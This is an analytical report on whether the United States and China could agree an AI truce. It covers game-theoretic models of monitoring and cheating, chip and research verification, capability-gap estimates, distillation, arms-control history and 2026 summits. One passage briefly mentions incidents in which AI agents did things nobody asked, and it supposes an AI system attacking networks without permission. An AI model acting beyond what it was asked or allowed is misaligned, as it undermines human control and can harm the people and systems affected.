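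In Gan's model, similar chances of winning a race help a truce, although similar computing power hurts it. In the main example, each country expects half of the strategic control in a race, despite the leader's head start, and the last possible month is 18.9. That falls to 10.8 if the leader expects 55 percent, and to 2.9 if it expects 60 percent. A follower that expects a smaller share has less to lose if its cheating starts a race, so it is harder to deter. In practice, countries with similar computing power probably also have similar chances of winning, and Gan doesn't estimate which effect would be larger.

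### How much the dates can tell us

The inputs are illustrative. Gan took several from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, including the assumption that, at full speed, AI would go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring independently.

The chances of catastrophe in the payoffs are also much lower than those in the scenario. When Gan uses the scenario's risks, a race that starts at the beginning of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 2.3 percent for a 36-month truce. The leader would then rather let a cheat go ahead than join a race that dangerous. Since the threat to restart isn't credible, monitoring can't deter cheating. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, so a truce becomes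 possible at month 6.1, but only until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the truce reduces risk by less, the countries will pay less for monitoring, and the agreement fails almost immediately.

These dates are not forecasts for Plan A. Gan's example freezes AI when it has just automated machine-learning engineering, while Plan A would pause for five years near the top of the scale. Gan also leaves out false alarms, which would make a truce harder to keep, and repeated renewals, which might make it easier. But under Plan A too, if a pause lets countries accumulate the means to cheat, inspections have to get faster as it goes on.

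### Waiting for the other side to stop

Monitoring also matters for starting a truce. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange, and ask what happens if two companies are each slow to notice that the other has stopped.

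In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes only from developing AI, so it ends once both companies have stopped for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where both would rather stop together. With a delay, the company that stops first loses ground and remains in danger until its rival notices. The table uses the numbers from their example. If the model's unit of time is a year, a race in that example leads to disaster after one year on average. Values are multiples of a company's current yearly profit, and stopping together at once would be worth 10.

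| Average time to notice that the rival has stopped | Race forever | Stop first | Stop after noticing that the rival has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 7.7 | 8.9 |

If each company takes more than 15 years to notice what its rival is doing, it is an equilibrium for both to race until disaster, because if one stopped alone, disaster would probably strike before its rival followed. The cutoff is this long only because disaster comes so soon in the race. If disaster took almost two years on average, the cutoff would be six years.

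With faster news, both companies eventually stop, but each would rather stop second. This is a war of attrition, in which both sides suffer while each waits for the other to give way. At an average news delay of one year, stopping second is worth 2.2 more than stopping first. At three months the difference is only 1.2, so each gains less by holding out, and the expected time past the safe stopping point shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

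The same example shows how partial transparency can be dangerous when rivals distrust each other. It assumes each company sees only about an 8 percent chance that the other is the kind that would ever stop. If learning whether the other has stopped takes more than about 28 months, waiting for proof is too risky, and the companies may still manage to stop together. If it takes less than about seven months, it is worth stopping first. For delays between seven and 28 months, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. A truce between states that distrust each other might therefore need inspectors who can confirm compliance within months, even if slower inspections would be enough to deter cheating later.

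### Inspections that expose secrets

Faster and more thorough inspections can threaten the state being inspected. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. A state has to reveal enough about its weapons to convince a rival that it is complying, but not so much that the rival can exploit what it learns. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, which introduces a seminar by Vaynman, explains that monitoring can reveal other capabilities or targets.

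An auditor who checks a data centre for forbidden AI training might also learn how the country's best models work, or how to disable the building. This risk is probably greatest between close rivals, because a single stolen technique could put the inspecting country ahead.

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the cost of exposed secrets. In the main example, each unit of monitoring costs 27 at baseline, and a truce can't start if it costs more than 47. If the secrets lost to inspectors were worth three-quarters as much as the resources spent on monitoring, the total would exceed 47 and there would be no truce, even between a clear leader and a distant follower.

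Engineers are trying to design inspections that reveal fewer secrets. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record a data centre's network traffic. The operator would commit to its records in advance, and inspectors would check random samples on computers with no outside connection. They could then learn whether the data centre had trained a new model or only run approved ones, without carrying away the model's details. Plan A relies more on openness. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Axios that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". Inspections can't expose secrets that a country has already published, but the leading country would have to give up many of the ideas behind its lead.

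### What inspectors can check

Computing power is the easiest thing to verify. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that inspectors could check, now or soon, how much computing power a developer has, roughly where it is, and how it is divided between training models and running them. They could also check where training data came from and whether a developer has run safety tests.

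Much of the monitoring equipment still has to be built, which *Introducing Plan A* estimates will take one or two years. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* calls for hardware testbeds, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests a crude last resort if nobody trusts the monitoring devices, in which countries switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. That would stop new development but also sacrifice the economic benefits of existing AI.

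Controlling chips lengthens the response window as well as helping to catch cheating. In Gan's example, a cheating country can use its whole normal programme, including the chips it adds during the pause. Under Plan A, it could use only what it had hidden. Suppose two rivals are level, a six-month lead is decisive, and one of them hides 1.5 percent of the chips it has at the start of the pause, gets no more, and uses all the hidden chips for research. An original calculation with Gan's equations gives a response window of about 41 months instead of six, and the window no longer shrinks during the pause. If a 12-month lead is needed, the window is about 100 months, longer than Plan A's whole pause. Even close rivals could then keep a truce with little monitoring.

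This result requires inspectors to find nearly all the chips, which is far from certain. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Barnett points out that smuggled chips often leave no formal records, and that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it began. States may also refuse to open military data centres or classified research programmes, in which case even an honest state can't prove to its rival that they contain nothing forbidden. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* expects severe political difficulty in regulating mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons.

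The calculation also assumes that research methods do not improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the low end, a fixed store of hidden chips could do after a year what would have taken three times as many chips at the start. That is close to the fourfold yearly growth in computing power that shrinks the window in Gan's model. An agreement meant to last for years would therefore have to slow research as well as control chips.

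Research is much harder to watch. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that developers could have found about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the computing power of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes more chips, which are easier to detect.

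It also helps inspectors that few people, perhaps tens of thousands, can advance frontier AI. Many of the 28 methods Scher lists therefore involve watching people and organisations. Governments could offer whistleblowers money and asylum for their families, interview researchers, and place permanent auditors in AI companies, as the United States has done in its nuclear power plants since 1978. AI systems could search a company's code for forbidden research and report only violations. Inspectors could also demand access to suspected sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to such inspections, though none has used it. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, mostly because people and investors tend to obey the law.

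These methods will work less well as AI takes over the research, since a government can copy an AI researcher far more easily than it can secretly recruit a human one. Barnett adds that once a country has trained a dangerous model, it can't prove it has deleted every copy. The weights of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, and a model that needed 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. This is a serious problem for Plan A, which would pause only after both countries had AI as capable as the best human experts. Each government could keep a hidden copy and use it to look for better AI methods on a small number of chips. A pause that began before such systems existed would be easier to verify, but safety researchers would have less capable AI to help them.

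## How close the United States and China are, and whether they can tell

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a model called Kimi K3. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining American lead at a couple of weeks and cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that China had caught up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the lead was at least four months and probably six. These are estimates of the capability gap, the only one of the three measures of closeness that anyone has tried to estimate directly. The other two, the countries' chances of winning a race and the time China would need to catch up if America stopped, have to be inferred.

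### Months and percentages

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and uses it to work out how many months Chinese models trail American ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does something similar with its own tests (CAISI, 2026). Others compare scores directly and report the gap as a percentage, including Stanford HAI in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence (cited in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)) and the state newspaper China Daily in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). DeepSeek's researchers have also made an internal estimate, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

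| Estimate by | What is compared | Period | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best closed and open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's researchers | Top American models and DeepSeek's | October 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
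| Stanford HAI | Top American and Chinese models | March 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | American and Chinese models | June 2026 | 6 percent |
| China Daily | Top American and Chinese models | October 2026 | About 3 percent |

Open-weight models are models anyone can download. The strongest of them are Chinese, but the second row is only a rough guide to China's position.

The gap looks tiny in percentages compared with months, and CAISI's method shows why. It calculates a model's chance of solving a task from the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. An extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, which makes GPT-5.5's odds on any task about 12 times DeepSeek's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek should solve it about 7 percent of the time. If GPT-5.5 solves an easier task 99 percent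 of the time, DeepSeek should solve it 89 percent of the time. The two models actually scored 100 and 97 percent on one mathematics contest, but 78 and 44 percent on an unpublished software-engineering test. A 3 percent gap therefore means little unless we know which tests it is based on.

The choice of tests also explains why DeepSeek's published results imply a lag of about two months and CAISI's imply eight. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included two that developers could not have trained on. CAISI is part of the American government, but it checked for errors by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own results. Its held-out tests are good evidence that public benchmarks overstate DeepSeek's abilities.

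Kimi K3 is even more uneven. It came third on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, just behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Counterpoint Research, *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave Chinese dominate open frontier models*, 2026). It beat both at building the visible parts of websites. But it scored only about 39 percent on the hardest problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath, while some American models scored close to 90 (The Decoder, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*). British and American government testers also found it well below the frontier at cyberattacks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The mathematics and cyberattack results matter more here, because a decisive advantage would presumably depend more on those skills than on web design.

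Even a lag measured in months can mislead. Epoch AI found that open models were 8 index points behind the frontier in early 2026. The frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points would normally take nearly seven months, but the measured lag was only four. This can happen when the frontier has just jumped, because a follower may be only a few months behind the old frontier but far below the new one. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Kimi K3, which he thinks is fewer months behind than its predecessors were, "but the months are denser now". A country could close the gap in months while the gap in capability grew.

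### Chips and borrowed techniques

Today's models reflect the chips their developers had months ago. Comparisons of Chinese and American chip production leave out the American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to developing Kimi K3, according to a report cited in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026).

On November 19, 2026, the United States began to close this route. Anyone supplying American chips to a data centre abroad now needs an export licence if the centre gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. According to insiders cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), it expects the time between its major models to grow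 from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, had planned to release its next flagship model in November and may now have to wait until 2027. If these accounts are right, the gap will probably widen, whatever its size today.

Chinese developers also learn from American models by distillation. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried in Deccan Chronicle as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), found that the methods are becoming more sophisticated. American companies have become better at blocking them, which partly explains Z.ai's delay. DeepSeek's researchers think their lag could grow to nine months if they lost this access completely. But to cut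 off access, blocking has to cover every good model. When OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it turned to models from Google and Meta, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

Other techniques spread openly and in both directions. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that programmers in each country adopted the other's open models, at similar rates just after release. Around major American policy events, such as new export controls, Chinese developers copied open AI projects for their own use much more than American developers did. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing power after the 2022 controls. Export controls may therefore slow China now but eventually leave it less dependent on American ideas.

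That dependence affects catch-up time. The table applies the simple version of Gan's formula to three of the lags, using two of Gan's values for the share of progress a follower borrows from the leader. It also gives an illustrative chance of winning, assuming, as Gan does, that arriving a year earlier multiplies a company's odds by 2.5.

| American lead | America's chance of winning | Months to catch up, if China borrows 81% of its progress | Months to catch up, if it borrows 41% |
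|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 51% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 months | 58% | 8 | 5 |
| 8 months | 65% | 16 | 10 |

Nobody has measured what share China actually borrows. Changing the share from one of these two values to the other changes the catch-up time by more than half, so it matters almost as much as the dispute over whether the lag is four months or eight.

### Models that outsiders haven't seen

All the published comparisons use released models, but the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. The true gap is the public gap plus the time American companies hold their models back, minus the time Chinese companies do. Suppose the public gap is six months. If American companies hold models back for four months and Chinese companies for one, the true gap is nine months. If those delays are reversed, it is three months.

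The first case seems more likely for companies. Chinese firms have relied on open releases to win users, which gives them a reason to publish quickly, though holding a model back stops rivals from distilling it. A secret government project in either country wouldn't appear in any of the figures, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a model is late or already finished and in private use.

China probably knows less about America's best AI than America knows about China's. Because DeepSeek published V4's weights, CAISI could run the model itself on chips in the cloud. Chinese testers can't do that with a closed American model, and they can't test an unreleased one at all without espionage. Rendall and colleagues add that countries can't count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised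 its systems.

### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

A small gap doesn't show that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and Rendall and colleagues think it isn't yet. Much of the explicit talk of racing is American. In 2024, for example, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. The Chinese policy documents that Jin and colleagues studied link open AI to building an industry, setting technical standards and becoming self-reliant. At a conference in 2026, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would have good reason to stop its companies from giving away their best models.

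Chinese companies are, however, building very large models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and Z.ai designed its delayed flagship with about 3 trillion. The scale of the suspected distillation also suggests that these companies badly want to reach the frontier.

The evidence that China is racing mostly concerns its companies, while the evidence against mostly concerns its government. Both could be right, since a company can try to build the most advanced models for profit while the state cares more about putting AI to use. Publishing models openly is also weak evidence of restraint, because it is a sensible strategy for any follower that wants users and outside help. Stronger evidence of racing would be China starting to keep its best models secret and putting most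 of its chips into one state project. Anthropic has observed that Chinese companies are publishing their best models less often, which could be an early sign of this, but companies also stop publishing models when they have one worth selling.

### When it is safer to know

Even if better measurement could settle how close the countries are, it might not make them safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they can see each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that this effect depends on how much luck is involved in the race.

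Their model has the same choices and payoffs as *Racing to the Precipice*, including the enmity that makes a rival's safe victory worth less to a state than its own. Each state's performance is still its capability minus its safety, but the better performer is no longer certain to win. Its chance of winning follows the earlier logistic curve, with its lead in performance as Δ and the race's decisiveness, *m*, in place of 1/σ. When *m* is near 0, the winner is almost random, and when *m* is very large, the better performer always wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

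Emery-Xu and colleagues solve three versions of this game:

- If neither state knows even its own capability, both choose the same safety. Neither knows whether it needs to take risks to win, so both are reluctant to.
- If each knows only its own capability, strong states are careful and weak states gamble. The worst outcomes come when both are weak.
- If both capabilities are public, safety depends on the gap. States that are far apart compete less, and states that are close cut corners to get ahead.

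The first version is always at least as safe as the second. Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge depends on *m*. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below 6, and private knowledge is safer when it is above 6. At 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65 percent chance of winning. Public knowledge leads rivals to cut fewer corners when they are far apart and more when they are close. When *m* is low, luck matters more, so even close rivals gain little by cutting corners and public knowledge does less harm.

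When two states know they are tied, cutting safety by 0.01 raises a state's chance of winning by 0.01 × *m*/4, and winning is better than losing by the enmity times the safety level. The cut also lowers the state's payoff by 0.01 when it wins, which happens half the time. The gain and loss balance when safety is 2 divided by (*m* × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the risk of disaster for ties and for two larger known gaps, calculated for this report from the model's formulas with an enmity of 0.9.

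| Known gap in capability | *m* = 5 | *m* = 10 | *m* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 78% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 68% | 73% |
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 4% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would give up. But he offered no proof, and the Americans, who believed they were behind, built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 they had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that proof of a large Soviet lead might have prevented this race. Sputnik, by contrast, was public proof that the rivals were close, and it started the space race. Both cases fit the model, but they are a weak test of it. They involve the same countries in the same month, October 1957, so it is hard to separate the effect of the boast from the effect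 of the satellite.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that decisiveness rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published key results. By 1942 the path was much clearer, and the United States was spending heavily and keeping its work secret. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities helps most early and becomes more dangerous near the end. Nobody knows how far along AI is. Developers have become good at turning chips into better models, which suggests a high *m*, but they don't know exactly what building superintelligence would require.

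The loser's AI may also be dangerous, and the model can account for this by letting both states' safety affect the risk. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability and enmity is 0.9, states that share responsibility for the risk equally choose only 55 percent as much safety as when only the winner's safety mattered, provided they were not already choosing maximum safety.

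States in the model can't bluff, spy or make agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information can help states that are able to respond to each other.

### What the estimates mean for each side of the argument

On the illustrative odds above, none of the lags rules out a truce on equal terms. Risk-averse states with square-root utility accept one if the leader's chance of winning is below about 71 percent, and even an eight-month lead gives America only a 65 percent chance. If arriving early counts twice as much, an eight-month lead gives America a 77 percent chance, and it would refuse. Inspections are harder to arrange. In Gan's main example, a truce needs a response window of at least 6.89 months, and a follower four months behind leaves that much time only if it borrows at least 70 percent of its progress.

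The difference between a four-month and an eight-month lead matters greatly to people who want America to use its lead for safety. Amodei wants an extra year or two. If China borrows most of its progress from America, an eight-month lead could allow a complete halt of 16 months, but a four-month lead would allow only eight. A two-week lead would leave almost no time for a halt. The smaller the lead, the more this plan depends on an agreement with China.

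The gap between the two countries matters least to people who favour restraint because of a shared risk, but it still affects how dangerous a failed truce would be. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a race is far riskier between states that know they are close than between states that know they are far apart.

Each side could also believe that it is ahead or soon will be. American officials can point to CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lead and to models that nobody outside the laboratories has seen. Chinese officials can point to a shrinking gap of 3 percent. Suppose each government thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning. With square-root utility, each demands at least 56 percent of the prize, so no division satisfies both. A shared risk of ruin could make a deal possible. If both also believed that a race had at least a 6 percent chance of ruining them, and considered ruin as bad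 as defeat, each would accept an equal split.

The same mistake can make a race safer. Suppose two states are actually tied, with *m* at 10 and an enmity of 0.9, but each is convinced that it is 0.3 ahead and that its rival knows it. Each then chooses the level of safety that a comfortable leader would, and the risk of disaster is 62 percent, compared with 78 percent if both knew the truth. If each thought it was 0.3 behind, the risk would be 82 percent. Correcting two governments' overconfidence could therefore make a truce possible, but if they still failed to agree, the race would be more dangerous.

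## What arms control, the 2026 summits, war games and experiments show

Governments have tried to stop arms races before, both when they were evenly matched and when one was far ahead. If a truce makes more sense the more evenly matched the rivals are, those that were evenly matched should have found it easier to reach and keep agreements. The table lists four well-known attempts.

| Attempt | How close the rivals were | What they agreed | What happened next |
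|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-German naval talks, 1912 | Germany had about 60 percent of Britain's strength in modern battleships | Nothing | Germany passed its planned naval increase |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | The United States and Britain were to be level, with Japan at 60 percent | Fixed ratios and a ten-year halt to battleship building | The treaty held until Japan left at the end of 1936 |
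| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Only the United States had the atomic bomb | Nothing | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Roughly level overall | Limits on missile defences and a freeze on missile launchers | The limits on defences lasted 30 years, but warhead numbers kept rising |

### Two naval races with the same gap

In February 1912, Britain's war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to see whether Germany would slow its naval building. In return, Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality if Germany went to war without being the aggressor. Britain would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany, because a broader promise might have left France to fight alone. Germany then passed a law to expand its navy. Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy, announced that Britain would keep a 60 percent lead over Germany in dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships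 of the time. He also proposed a "naval holiday", in which both countries would skip a year's building, but Germany refused.

Britain was ahead and could afford to stay ahead, so it had little reason to accept Germany's terms. This fits the idea that the state in the lead is harder to bring into an agreement. But the naval race slowed without a treaty. Germany began to spend more on its army, and in 1913 its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, indicated that he could accept a ratio of about 16 to 10 in Britain's favour.

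Ten years later, Japan agreed by treaty to almost the same ratio. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American figure, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew that it would accept 60. In return for Japan's agreement, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made Japan safer in its own region.

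Expectations about an unlimited race explain the success in 1922 and the failure in 1912 better than closeness does, because the gap between leader and follower was about the same in both negotiations. In 1922, both sides expected such a race to go badly. Japan's navy was taking about a third of the national budget, and its navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, thought Japan could not outbuild a country with a much larger economy. The United States could have won the race, but Congress didn't want to pay for it. In 1912, Germany still hoped its fleet would win political concessions, and Britain thought it could afford the race.

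The Washington treaty had no inspectors, but it could work without them because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. Competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty didn't limit in number. The treaty ended partly because Japanese nationalists had always resented Japan's lower ratio. Japan demanded equality in 1934, failed to get it, and announced that it would leave. Britain and the United States, which had equal ratios, stayed. This suggests that unequal terms can work for over a decade but may not last, though Britain and the United States were also on much better terms with each other than either was with Japan.

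### The bomb and the missile

The United States was furthest ahead in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented its plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity and inspect every country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its roughly nine bombs once the controls were working.

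The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban and destroy the bombs before working out the controls. Each side asked the other to take the larger risk first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own project while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. The United States, under the Soviet plan, would have disarmed without being able to check what the Soviet Union was doing. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the UN commission voted on the American plan in December 1946, and it went no further.

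Stalin also had little reason to accept a deal that would leave him behind, because he could expect to catch up. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies had obtained details of the American design. The first Soviet test came just over four years after the first American one.

The path to SALT I is the best historical evidence for Goldstein and Salib's claim, because it involves the same two countries, first with unequal arsenals and later with more evenly matched ones. In January 1964, when the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, President Johnson proposed a freeze, and the Soviet Union rejected it. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles, the United States had more than twice as many warheads, and each could destroy the other even after being attacked. The two then agreed to freeze the number of launchers for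 five years, at 1,054 land-based missiles for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union.

They also signed a treaty limiting missile defences to two sites each. That treaty mattered more for stability, because a country with good enough defences might have thought it could attack and survive the retaliation. It restricted one way of gaining a decisive advantage while neither side was close to doing so. Both countries could check compliance by satellite, and they promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

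The limits on launchers did much less to slow the arms race. They did not restrict how many warheads each missile could carry, where the United States was ahead. Both countries added warheads to their missiles, and when the Soviet Union caught up in this too, American missile silos became more vulnerable. An agreement to pause AI training could fail in a similar way if it limited the size of models but not the methods for making better use of them.

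### How much four cases can show

These four attempts are weak evidence that close rivals are more likely to reach agreements. Germany in 1912 was as close to Britain as Japan was to the United States in 1922, yet only Japan and the United States reached an agreement. Even if the two closest pairs had been the only ones to agree, that would happen by luck one time in six when two of four attempts succeed.

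Between 1946 and 1972, satellites also made it possible to count missiles without sending inspectors, and both countries lived through the Cuban missile crisis. Parity may have made SALT I possible, but so may either of these. The four cases are also all famous, and a fair test would include rivals that reached parity but never started talks, as well as agreements that were forgotten because they worked quietly.

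The weapons also differ from AI in how much a small lead could matter. A few extra battleships in 1922 or missiles in 1972 would not have let one side disarm the other, so a small violation was tolerable. The atomic bomb in 1946 came closest to giving one country a decisive advantage, and the negotiations to control it failed. History therefore gives some reason to think that parity helps when small leads are not decisive, which is also the case in which parity does best in the models. It offers almost no evidence about a tie in which the first side to break out would win.

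### Whether equal power brings peace

International relations scholars have used data on wars to study a broader version of this question. Balance-of-power theorists such as Hans Morgenthau argued that equal power keeps the peace because neither side can expect an easy victory. In *World Politics* (1958), A. F. K. Organski argued instead that war is less likely when one state is dominant, because that state doesn't need to fight and weaker states don't dare to. In his theory of power transition, war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up.

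Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They looked at pairs of the strongest powers over periods of about 20 years between 1860 and 1975, and measured power mainly by national income.

| Balance between the two powers | Periods without war | Periods with war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Level, neither overtaking the other | 6 | 0 |
| Level, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

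All the wars happened when one country was overtaking the other, rather than when the two were level and staying level. This agrees with Powell's theory that rapid shifts in power are more dangerous than any particular balance. But there are only 20 periods, and the five with war are not independent evidence because they come from a handful of conflicts that involved several of the same countries.

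Larger studies give mixed results. In *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965* (1972), J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey measured how concentrated power was among the major powers. They found less war in the nineteenth century when power was more evenly spread, but less in the twentieth when it was more concentrated. Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) compared pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found war less likely when one side was overwhelmingly stronger, though this mattered less than whether the two were neighbours. Most later studies of pairs have also found more fighting between states of similar strength.

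These findings challenge the view that parity is peaceful in itself, but they are compatible with Goldstein and Salib's narrower claim that parity makes an agreement more worthwhile. Evenly matched rivals could have the most to gain from a deal and also the most dangerous relationship without one. The findings also concern national power and war, and a country can catch up in AI while its economy, army and nuclear forces hardly change. Still, Organski and Kugler's table suggests that the risk depends on whether the countries are drawing level or passing each other, which a measure of the current gap can't show.

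### American and Chinese diplomacy in 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks restarted in 2026. According to Asia Times (2026), news of a planned dialogue came on July 21, the same month that Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to narrow the American lead. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

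If that were true, it would be an example of a close race pushing the leader to negotiate. But Chinese state media have an obvious interest in describing events this way. American officials also had other reasons to want talks, including a series of incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had asked them to do. And Chinese commentators themselves expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI further, as a leader trying to keep its lead would be expected to do.

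Trump and Xi met in Washington in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a White House fact sheet listed two results on AI. The first was a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, due to meet by November. The second was a channel for the governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The fact sheet used "super intelligence" as Trump's preferred name for AI, so the term did not mean that the two countries had agreed on anything specific to AI that far exceeds human ability.

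Both governments confirmed the incident channel and agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). "Involved" could mean anything from choosing every target to approving a plan that an AI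 system then carries out.

The two leaders also differed in public, with Xi calling for cooperation on safety and Trump rejecting global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. The new American licence requirement for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies took effect on the day of the meeting. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip curbs among the things that could test the improvement in relations.

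None of the announced measures limits how fast either country develops AI. Neither government has accepted a cap on computing power, a pause or inspections, so there is no truce in the sense used here. A rule about military decisions restricts one use of AI but not its development. Such a rule would also be hard to enforce, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a person made a decision or just approved a machine's recommendation.

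The incident channel could still prevent a war. If an AI system attacked Chinese networks without anyone's permission, the United States could say so quickly, and China might believe it. The channel would do little about a deliberate breakout, because a government that was cheating wouldn't report itself.

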